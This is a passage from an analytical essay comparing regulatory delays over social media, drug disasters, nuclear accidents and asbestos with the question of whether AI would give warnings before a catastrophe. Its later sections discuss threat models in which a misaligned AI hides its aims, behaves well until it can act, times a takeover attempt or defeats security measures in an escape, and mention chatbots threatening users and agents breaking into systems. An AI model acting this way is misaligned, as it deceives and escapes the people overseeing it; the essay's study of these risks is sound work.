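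Evidence on the effects of social media stayed poor partly because nearly every teenager now uses it, which leaves few to compare with, and because people are bad at estimating their own use. The products also kept changing, so a study of Facebook in 2005 is of little help in understanding TikTok's algorithmic video feed. Companies also held the most useful data. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a 2020 Meta study in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filings, Meta stopped the project and did not publish the result. Meta responded that the method was flawed. The company has also used the lack of scientific agreement as a defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026) reports Meta's argument that the states' claims should fail because psychiatry's diagnostic manual does not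 list social media addiction.

### What caused the delay

Missing proof was not the main obstacle to action on social media, since Australia and a Los Angeles jury both acted without it. Weak evidence slowed things down mostly by giving the companies an argument. Official reviewers of the science also disagreed about what to do without proof. In 2023 the US National Academies found that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, while the Surgeon General, the country's chief public health spokesman, concluded that nobody could yet call it safe enough for children.

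Legal immunity had a more direct effect in the United States. A family sued MySpace in 2006 after a man their 14-year-old daughter had met on the site sexually assaulted her, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2007 under Section 230. In 2021, in *Lemmon v. Snap*, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over a Snapchat feature that displayed a driver's speed, because the claim concerned the feature's design rather than anyone's posts. That argument opened the way to the cases of 2026. The appeals court ruled about fourteen years after the MySpace dismissal and five years before the Los Angeles verdict, although bolder plaintiffs might have tried the argument sooner.

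Immunity can't be the whole explanation, because Britain, the EU and Australia never gave platforms immunity as broad as Section 230's and still took more than fifteen years from Facebook's launch to bring in most of their main rules. Lobbying also contributed to the delay. The US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Meta spent over $24 million on federal lobbying that year. Opposition to regulation also came from civil liberties groups, which feared censorship, and a federal judge blocked California's law on the design of online services for children on free-speech grounds in 2023.

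People also come to depend on a product, which is the entrenchment that Collingridge feared. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to leave alone, but would pay $28 to have most students at their college, themselves included, leave. Many people may therefore use a service they wish did not exist, and none of them can fix that by quitting alone. Meta reasoned similarly about its competitors when it made part of its settlement depend on their accepting similar terms.

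### What carries over to AI

Procedural delay seems the most likely part of this history to recur with AI. A new AI law has to pass through the same consultations, parliaments and courts as the Online Safety Act did, and a company with billions at stake can contest it at each stage. Governments may decide to act sooner, however, because officials remember social media and AI has reached a mass public faster than the internet did.

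Section 230 may matter less for chatbots, because the developer itself supplies the words, though that legal question remains open. The New Mexico ruling may reflect this difference. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the judge, who thought he could not order changes to Meta's feed, did order the company to stop its AI chatbots from engaging children in romantic or sexualised conversations.

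The scientific dispute over social media carries over to only some harms from AI. If companion chatbots make teenagers lonelier, researchers will again struggle to measure the effect because use is universal, the product keeps changing and the data are in private hands. A company whose computers an AI agent has broken into doesn't need a large study to know that something happened. Slower progress would help with harms like loneliness because findings about one version of a product would stay relevant for longer. A simple calculation of lags leaves out this benefit.

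Governments could also make repeated attempts to regulate social media. Australia could raise its fines after a weak start because another year of poor age checks, though serious for some children, does limited and mostly reversible damage to society as a whole. With an AI system that could do irreversible harm, there might be only one chance to get a safeguard right.

The comparison also suffers from selection bias, because people remember social media because the response was slow and may forget harms that engineers removed in a month. Still, social media is some evidence against the view that slowing AI capabilities would be enough. Endless scrolling, "like" counts and notifications did not depend on rapid technical progress, and most had existed for over a decade when a jury first considered them. During much of that time, society became more dependent on social media.

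## Why did some accidents change the rules within a year while others took decades?

Social media harmed people gradually and in many places at once. When an accident kills many people within a few weeks, the rules sometimes change much faster. In the United States, Congress passed new drug laws within a year of each of two medical disasters, and the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body nine months after a reactor accident. Britain banned asbestos a century after a factory inspector first reported that it injured workers. But the quick reforms took longer than their dates suggest, because people had usually done much of the work before the accident.

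### Three quick responses

In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as a tablet. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is used in antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. On 11 October, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the American Medical Association heard of deaths in Oklahoma, and its laboratory identified the poison. Almost all of the 239 field inspectors and chemists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) searched for the medicine and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed more than 100 people (105 by the count in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic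 Act*).

Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. On 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports, President Roosevelt signed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA notes, however, that the bill spent five years in Congress. The deaths prompted Congress to advance the bill and strengthen its rules on drugs.

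Thalidomide, a sedative that European doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused deformities in more than 10,000 children in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In the United States, the FDA's Frances Kelsey refused to approve it because the company's safety data were inadequate. The 1938 law, passed after an earlier disaster, gave her the power to refuse, which limited the harm. Even so, 17 American children were born with deformities because the company had already given the drug to about 1,200 doctors for trials. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) explains that Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug companies since 1959, mainly about prices and misleading advertising, but his original bill lacked support. After the thalidomide story broke in July 1962, he added safety provisions, and Congress passed the new version unanimously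 on 2 October. According to *Orphans in the Market*, the bill had by then lost most of its measures on price competition.

The number of thalidomide victims does not explain how quickly countries changed their drug laws. West Germany, where the drug originated and thousands of affected children were born, did not pass a law requiring full proof of safety and effectiveness until 1976. Britain relied on a voluntary committee until it passed the Medicines Act in 1968. The United States had far fewer victims but acted sooner. Its regulator had already resisted the drug, and a senator already had a drug bill.

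After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, the nuclear industry responded without needing a new law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable effects on anyone's health but sweeping changes to operator training, emergency planning and oversight. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) delivered its report on 30 October. By December, nine months after the accident, the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and share lessons between plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they acted because another accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them. The institute then had to get dozens of plants to run more safely.

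### A century of asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, traces what followed. In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked his account, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a British government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with the material for 20 years or more. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968.

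Part of the delay in regulating asbestos came from how slowly the diseases developed. Lung cancer usually appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker's first exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. By the time researchers had measured the damage done by past conditions, factories had become less dusty. Companies could then say that the danger was over, and nobody could test that claim for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". In 1955, for example, Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer, but too few workers had spent 20 years in the improved conditions to show whether those conditions were safe.

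In 1979 a British inquiry recommended tighter asbestos limits and licences for removal work. A 1982 television documentary finally prompted the government to adopt these recommendations. It followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old dying of mesothelioma after working for a few months in an asbestos plant. The government lowered the limits further in 1984 and banned asbestos completely in 1999. According to a Dutch estimate made for Greenpeace, the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965 rather than 1993.

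### Tobacco, cars and where to start the clock

Smoking, like asbestos, killed people one at a time and long after they were first exposed, and the rules on it changed slowly. Studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but cigarette companies spent years casting doubt on the evidence. Congress required a mild warning on packets only after the Surgeon General's report of 1964, and the FDA gained authority over tobacco in 2009.

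Road crashes are sudden and their victims are obvious, but a fatal crash usually kills only one or two people, and Americans mostly blamed drivers. About 47,000 people died on US roads in 1965. That November the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed car design. General Motors had detectives investigate his private life, and in March 1966 its president apologised before a Senate committee. In September President Johnson signed the first federal law requiring safety standards for vehicles sold to the public. By then, researchers at Cornell University had been studying crash injuries for more than a decade, and a 1964 law already required safety standards for cars the government bought.

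| Case | Earlier warning or proposal | Event that ended the delay | Change | Time from event | Time from earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety (US) | Bill, 1933 | Elixir deaths, October 1937 | Law, June 1938 | 8 months | 5 years |
| Drug testing (US) | Hearings, 1959 | Thalidomide news, July 1962 | Law, October 1962 | 3 months | 3 years |
| Nuclear operations (US) | Near miss, September 1977 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, December 1979 | 9 months | 2 years |
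| Car safety (US) | First recorded death, 1899 | Nader's book, November 1965 | Law, September 1966 | 10 months | 67 years |
| Tobacco (US) | Cancer studies, 1950 | Surgeon General's report, January 1964 | Labelling law, July 1965 | 18 months | 15 years |
| Asbestos (UK) | Inspector's report, 1898 | Documentary, 1982 | Licensing and lower limits, 1984 | 2 years | 86 years |

Even in the slow cases, the last stage took two years or less. Dramatic events mostly ended delays when the knowledge or proposal already existed, and did little to speed up the search for a response. In the 2013 follow-up to its first volume, the European Environment Agency made much the same complaint as the lawyers who describe a pacing problem, and judged that the gap had widened since 2001. The agency did not measure the lag, but if its broad impression is right, more of the preparation has to happen before the damaging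 event.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials and others working on health and transport policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists refine, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a change in the problems or the politics gives advocates a chance to join all three. It soon closes, because attention shifts or people think they have dealt with the matter. Advocates therefore keep proposals ready and attach them to whatever problem comes along, as Kefauver did.

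A law passed this way may only loosely fit the event that prompted it. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so the new requirement to prove that drugs were effective would not by itself have kept it off the market. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the rules of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and objects that they entrenched animal testing, even though thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice. Ballentine points out, however, that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the poison in the elixir. Animal tests could therefore reveal one danger but give false reassurance about another.

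*After Disaster* (Thomas Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". These are sudden, relatively rare, and harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come. They affect a particular place or community, and the public learns of them at about the same time as officials. Birkland found that their effect depended heavily on whether an organised group of experts and advocates was ready to use them. Scientists and engineers formed such a group for earthquakes, while the one for hurricanes was much weaker. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill led to a US oil pollution law within 17 months, after Congress had argued over similar bills since the 1970s.

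Many AI researchers expect governments to accept costly rules only after a harmful incident or near miss. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, objects that AI incidents could be too severe, and the time to respond too short, for institutions to learn from experience as nuclear regulators did. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and public agencies would file response plans for particular scenarios in advance. Advocates would then have plans to draw on when one of Kingdon's policy windows opened. Companies have reasons to resist, since vague plans leave them more freedom than specific ones.

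### What separated the quick cases from the slow ones

Five features might explain the difference: sudden harm, a clear cause, an identifiable maker, an existing regulator and a reform already drafted. The cases support some of these more than others. Sudden harm mattered when it was also concentrated, which is why the elixir deaths prompted Congress to act and a far larger number of scattered car crashes did not. A clear cause also helped, since a laboratory could identify the poison in the elixir but could not show that smoking had caused a particular tumour.

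Having an identifiable maker is a weaker explanation for quick rule changes. Asbestos and cigarettes came from well-known companies, which used their money to fight back. Directors of Turner Brothers, which owned the Rochdale factory, tried to stop Doll from publishing his results. The size of the industry and its importance to workers and towns may matter more than whether people can name the firm. Having a regulator is also not enough if it rarely uses its powers, as was the case with the British factory inspectors for 37 years.

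In most of the quick cases a reform had already been drafted, but a draft alone was not enough to get a law through Congress. Dinitrophenol, a drug sold for weight loss in the 1930s, killed and blinded people while the bill that became the 1938 law was pending. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained that the deaths were continuing in 1937. The United States had a regulator, a known cause and a bill, but the injuries did not cause the sudden, concentrated shock that Elixir Sulfanilamide did.

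Leaded petrol is a harder case to explain, because it took decades to regulate despite an early public shock. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill after making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Newspapers reported the deaths widely, several places banned the fuel, and the additive's maker suspended sales in May 1925. The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which examined 252 men over several months and found no good grounds for a ban. The committee warned that wider use might create new dangers and called for more study, but sales resumed and the industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. The federal government began phasing out lead in petrol in 1973, partly because it damaged the catalytic converters that new cars needed, and ended the sale of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

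The case had the first three features on the list above but lacked a strong regulator and a drafted law, which partly explains the result. It also shows that the list should include whether an accident reveals the larger danger. This one revealed the danger of breathing concentrated additive in a factory, but the greater danger came from years of exhaust fumes. Making the factories safer therefore seemed to solve the problem. People can respond quickly to a warning and still leave the larger risk in place if they fix only the form of harm they have seen.

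### Near misses

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading readings led operators to interfere with the emergency cooling. Operators at Three Mile Island did the same 18 months later. The Ohio reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The President's Commission found that the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should have done. An engineer at the manufacturer had written an internal memo warning that the same failure at full power could well damage the fuel.

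Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people react to near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Their participants, who included students, NASA staff and contractors, read about a manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that a design flaw ruined it, and some that the flaw appeared but luck saved the mission. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions. In another experiment, participants operating a simulated Mars rover were more willing to drive through bad weather if they knew it had survived earlier storms undamaged.

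Some loss of fear can be reasonable. Suppose engineers think a storm has either a 5% or a 40% chance of wrecking a rover and consider the two equally likely, so the average risk is 22.5%. After the rover survives three storms, the lower figure is about four times as likely as the higher one, and the average falls to 12%. But this reasoning does not apply when people already know the odds. In a later study of hurricanes with Matthew Cronin (2011), Dillon and Tinsley told participants the probability of damage, yet those who had previously escaped through luck were less inclined to evacuate. The three researchers found in 2012 that the way a near miss was presented could reverse the effect. People took more care when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, and less when they saw it as a disaster that had not happened.

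In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process inside NASA, which launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, though the design allowed for no such damage. Each time a shuttle came back safely, engineers analysed the damage and judged it an acceptable risk, until they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. In her account they mostly followed the rules, which made the problem harder to see.

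The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident found that the discussion had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, among which temperature seemed to make little difference. Counting every flight, all four with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. NASA redesigned the joints but did not apply the lesson about O-rings to the shuttle's insulating foam. Loose foam had struck shuttles for years without disaster before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

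### False alarms

Acting early can also go wrong. After a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu in February 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The government stopped the vaccinations in December because the vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

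The evidence is less clear on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes and found more casualties in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter. Tornado warnings are also more frequent than calls to halt a profitable product, and easier to obey.

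False alarms among regulations may be rarer than people assume. In a 2013 European Environment Agency volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged that only four, including the swine flu campaign, were in fact false alarms. Many of the others were real risks or questions that scientists had not settled. The result depends on which alarms critics had chosen to complain about, and the agency has long favoured precaution.

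### The accidents that nobody remembers

People studying the history of reform compare the accidents that changed the law and leave out those that did not, which is the same kind of mistake as in the charts before the *Challenger* launch. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars of regulation commonly say that new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Even if that were true of every law, it would not tell us how often a tragedy leads to a law. Suppose that 10 of 100 serious accidents bring quick reform, and that historians remember nine of those 10 but only 18 of the other 90. A third of the remembered accidents would then have led to quick reform, compared with a tenth of all the accidents.

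The slow cases are a biased sample too. The European Environment Agency chose its 14 original case studies from well-known hazards whose effects were already understood, which leaves out warnings that led nowhere and dangers that people dealt with early. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, adds that concentrating on one notorious drug, even thalidomide, can hide the institutional problems that came before it and survive the reform. Near misses may be the most biased sample. The Davis-Besse incident is famous because the worse accident at Three Mile Island later led investigators to look back for what people had missed. If Three Mile Island's valve had closed properly, few people outside the industry would have heard of either plant.

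## Would AI give a clear warning before a catastrophe?

The near miss at Davis-Besse became famous because of a later investigation. If an AI catastrophe could not be undone, there would be no such investigation to draw attention to an earlier near miss. The case for slower progress therefore depends on warnings that come early and that people recognise at the time.

### What counts as a warning shot

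A warning shot is a harm or near miss, well short of catastrophe, that is evidence of a larger danger of the same kind. An ordinary accident does harm but isn't evidence of anything much worse. If a delivery robot hits a cyclist because its brakes wore out, people learn only about the brakes. A laboratory demonstration provides evidence without harm. Researchers might build a test in which a model lies to avoid being shut down, but sceptics can reply that the test was contrived. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 went beyond a demonstration because their targets were real. A catastrophe does so much damage that people cannot recover and apply what they learned.

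It may take an investigation to tell these apart. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) imagines a trading program that is told only to maximise returns and sets off a worldwide sell-off to manipulate prices. If the cause were a typing error in the program's settings, this would be an ordinary accident. If the program had found on its own that a crash was profitable, the crash would be evidence about every system trained in a similar way. People watching the markets would see the same crash in both cases.

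*Preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot more narrowly, as a public display of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) that does not threaten human survival. This definition excludes misuse, where warnings seem more likely. Criminals differ in skill and patience, so some will probably try an AI-assisted attack before the tools are good enough, and fail in public. A misaligned system is harder to predict because it might have reason to wait.

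### Why weaker systems might fail first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), gave a reason to expect gradual progress. A worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact, so the world would have changed a great deal before anyone built a system able to take control of it. He defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. Even that would be extremely fast by ordinary standards, because doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

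Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to the pattern he describes. He thinks the best argument for a sudden jump is that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees after a fairly small biological change. But evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers train each generation of AI to be useful. Some people expect a system that can improve itself to race ahead, but he answers that a worse system would already have been improving itself more slowly.

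Gradual progress leads to warnings only if weaker systems fail where people can see them, and wide use makes this more likely. Suppose a fault appears once in every million uses. A developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a product used ten million times a day would show it about ten times daily. Uneven abilities also make visible failures more likely. A system might be good enough at hacking to break into a company but not good enough to hide the break-in. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives this unevenness as one reason to doubt the early assumption that things would go from seeming fine to being lost with little in between.

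*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is Christiano's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden catastrophe. Yudkowsky often imagines systems that hide their abilities until they are ready to act. Christiano objects that training rewards impressive work, so it would select against a system that held back. He argues that by the time an AI could design molecular machinery, another would already have done something slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect warnings about what AI can do, but a weaker one to expect warnings about what it would do if nobody could stop it, because a system could show all its skills and still conceal its aims.

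Even Christiano, who is known as an optimist, does not count on a "fire alarm" that would bring general agreement about the danger before AI poses a serious risk of extinction every year. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from early failures, even if they have to get alignment right the first time it really matters. But companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so early failures may never force them to solve it. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his estimate.

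### Why a dangerous system might behave well

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how the warnings could stop. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. Early on, such a system would gain most by being useful and looking harmless. Some would still fail visibly. For example, an automated company might run off with its customers' money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources when officials tried to decommission it. People would fix these faults and perhaps conclude that they were coping. If they were good at catching small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. Once society depended on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together, an influence-seeking system would have nothing more to gain by behaving well.

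A catastrophe could come without warning even if AI abilities improve gradually. Suppose a system can judge whether it would succeed before it is able to succeed. It would then make no serious attempt until the odds favoured it, so people would see no failures beforehand. One reply is that people who deceive others often get caught because some of them misjudge their chances. AI systems might give warnings in the same way if they vary as people do, but thousands of copies of one model would share the same judgement and so might all hold back together. However, a system due for replacement in a few months might have reason to act early despite poor odds, and so give a warning. Slower progress would weaken that reason because each model would stay in use for longer.

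If an AI system can hide that it is dangerous, a period without warning signs is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system would have a 50% chance of showing warning signs within a year. After a year without any, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 11%. If a dangerous system would have only a 10% chance of showing warning signs, the figure falls only to about 18%. A developer that overestimates how likely warning signs are will therefore become confident too quickly.

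### How quickly the window could close

Even a system that does not try to hide may give little warning if its successor is much more powerful. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from more efficient algorithms, and round the result down. They consider the estimate conservative and cannot rule out faster progress, because AI may speed up AI research.

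It is unknown how large the gap is between AI that can do noticeable harm and AI that can do irreversible harm. If crossing it took a thousandfold increase in effective computing, the warning period would last two years at thirtyfold annual growth, three years at tenfold, and six years at a little over threefold. AI abilities may not track computing closely enough for these figures to be reliable, but they illustrate how faster growth could shorten the warning period without any sudden leap. Christiano also expects it to take years rather than decades to go from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world, with a real chance that it takes only months.

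### Warnings that people explain away

In 2023 a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney threatened and insulted some of its users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in a reply to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, used the episode to argue that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Some people saw evidence that companies could not control their models, while others saw a minor bug that Microsoft could easily patch. The same conversations could support either view because nothing terrible had happened.

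*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes a related argument from its author's reaction to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022. Hearing a computer talk changed the author's views at once, but only because the author had spent years working out what such an ability would mean for safety and regulation. The post compares this preparation to setting up a row of dominoes, and hearing ChatGPT to knocking over the first. On this view, earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. People without that preparation may see the same event and do nothing.

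*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that a warning would be harder to dismiss if a model were caught defeating security measures in a way that only an escape attempt could explain. That would show both impressive skill and bad aims, while milder incidents would probably leave room for doubt. But a model able to do this might already have been able to cause a catastrophe some other way. The most convincing evidence may therefore come when there is least time to act on it.

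Whether an incident serves as a warning also depends on who is judging it. A failed escape attempt may alarm AI researchers, while a minister may need to see damage to a hospital or a bank. People can also accept that something went wrong and respond by developing AI further. They may decide that the system erred because it was not clever enough and build a more capable one. A government might even conclude that anything so powerful deserves more investment. Near misses tend to reassure people when the outcome was good, so a failed escape could make a company more confident in its defences.

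### Was the pandemic a fair test?

People can also recognise a danger and still do little about it. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares (2022) treats COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. In early 2021 Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to get governments to act sensibly on biological risks. His test case was gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. The pandemic had killed many millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and the research was often publicly funded and profited few people. If governments would not ban it even then, he argued, they would not restrain AI, where the commercial interests are enormous and the case for restraint is more abstract. By 2022 he thought campaigners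 had achieved "approximately nothing".

He took two answers seriously. One was that AI may need only modest help from governments, though he found this hard to understand. The other was that sensible advisers may have been too junior in 2021 and would have more influence twenty years later. He had some sympathy for this but doubted that advisers make much difference. He thought that anyone who relies on a warning shot has to explain why governments would listen better the next time.

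COVID-19 was a clear warning about pandemics, but it is a doubtful test of how governments treat warnings about gain-of-function research, because scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. The US government has also acted on smaller events. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories involving anthrax and forgotten smallpox samples, it paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS until 2017. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered another pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. These pauses were a partial response, short of the global ban Soares had in mind.

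Replies to Soares pointed to other cases in which governments responded strongly, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, the "millennium bug" in computer dates, the securing of Soviet nuclear weapons and the tracking of asteroids. Not all of those responses were wise, but they suggest that governments are more likely to respond strongly when decision-makers are in danger, the harm is sudden and a response is already available. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would need to do better than they ever have. Another reply suggested that leading AI companies might slow down after a warning even if no law changed, which could give safety researchers a couple of years.

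The most useful objection is that reform takes years. Someone who works on institutions replied that campaigners outside the movement expect six to ten years of effort, with many failures, before a significant reform. The campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, to negotiate drug prices took eight years and $100 million from one funder. Soares judged the response to one warning, the pandemic, less than three years after it began, which is too early to call the response a failure. But if six to ten years is normal, a warning about AI would have to come very early.

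### A race that a warning might not slow

Tan gives a reason why rational people could understand a warning perfectly and still not slow down. In this model two rivals, such as the United States and China, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Write *V* for the value of winning, *I* for the cost of deploying, *π* for the chance that the system is safe, and *D* for the loss each side suffers if it is not. When the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are

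Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

Both sides lose *D* in a catastrophe, whoever caused it, so subtracting one payoff from the other cancels *D* and leaves *πV* − *I*. Each side therefore prefers to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *V* = 30, *I* = 10, *π* = 0.8 and *D* = 100. Leading is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and following is worth −20, so deploying has a negative expected value but is still better than letting the rival do it. If a warning then persuades both sides that the loss would be 200, leading is worth −26 and following −40, so the advantage of leading is still 14. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which leading has a negative expected value but still beats following. The region runs from 12.5 to 37.5 before the warning, and the warning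 raises its upper end to 62.5.

A warning can even speed up the race. If each side thinks its rival would be more careless, with only a 0.75 chance of deploying safely, the advantage of going first rises from 19 to 24 after the warning. Tan concludes that a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs. Tan cites Christiano's 2019 post as predicting instead that a limited disaster would bring global cooperation, but Christiano wrote only that people might not manage a response until they had a clear warning.

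Tan's result depends most on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Let *q* be the chance that the rival would hold back if you did. Holding back is then the better choice when

*q*(1 − *π*)*D* > *πV* − *I*.

In the example, each side must be more than 70% confident in the other's restraint when the loss is 100, and more than 35% confident after the warning doubles the loss. *D* has an effect unless *q* is zero. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, restraint can be stable once the risk outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race starts, and that once a race is under way, each side treats the other's acceleration as given. They therefore disagree about how far each side's choice depends on the other's. A warning could make cooperation worthwhile, but the two sides would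 still need a way to make their promises believable.

A warning may also change people's estimate of *π*, the chance of safe deployment, which Tan's argument about warning shots holds constant. If both sides cut their estimate from 0.8 to 0.5, the smallest prize for which they would deploy rises from 12.5 to 20. With a prize of 30, they would deploy unless their estimate fell below one in three. Even in this model, evidence that AI is hard to control therefore deters deployment more than evidence that failure would be damaging, because a system that doesn't work wins no prize.

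Tan assumes that longer safety research raises *π*, but a side that takes the extra time has no protection if its rival deploys an unsafe system first. The result also depends on second place being worth almost nothing. Tan shows that sharing the prize removes the problem, and in the example the loser would need 40% of it. Making a careless developer post a deposit also works, but the deposit would have to be twice *D*, which Tan admits nobody could pay for a global disaster. A smaller one would still help. Reliable inspections could give the leader time for safety work by showing that its rival was years behind. Near the finish, however, the side that was behind might learn from the same inspections that it had to rush. Companies under one government seem the easiest case, because that government can impose deposits and inspections on all of them.

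### How many warnings would arrive in time?

Suppose that recognisable warnings arrive at a steady rate of *r* a year during a warning window of *W* years, and that a safeguard follows each one after a response lag of *L* years. A warning is early enough only if it comes at least *L* years before the window closes. The expected number of useful warnings is therefore

*r* × (*W* − *L*), or zero if *L* is greater than *W*.

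The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves. Halving the pace of progress doubles the window from one year to two.

| Warnings a year (*r*) | Lag (*L*) | Useful warnings if *W* = 1 year | Useful warnings if *W* = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 years | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0 | 0 |

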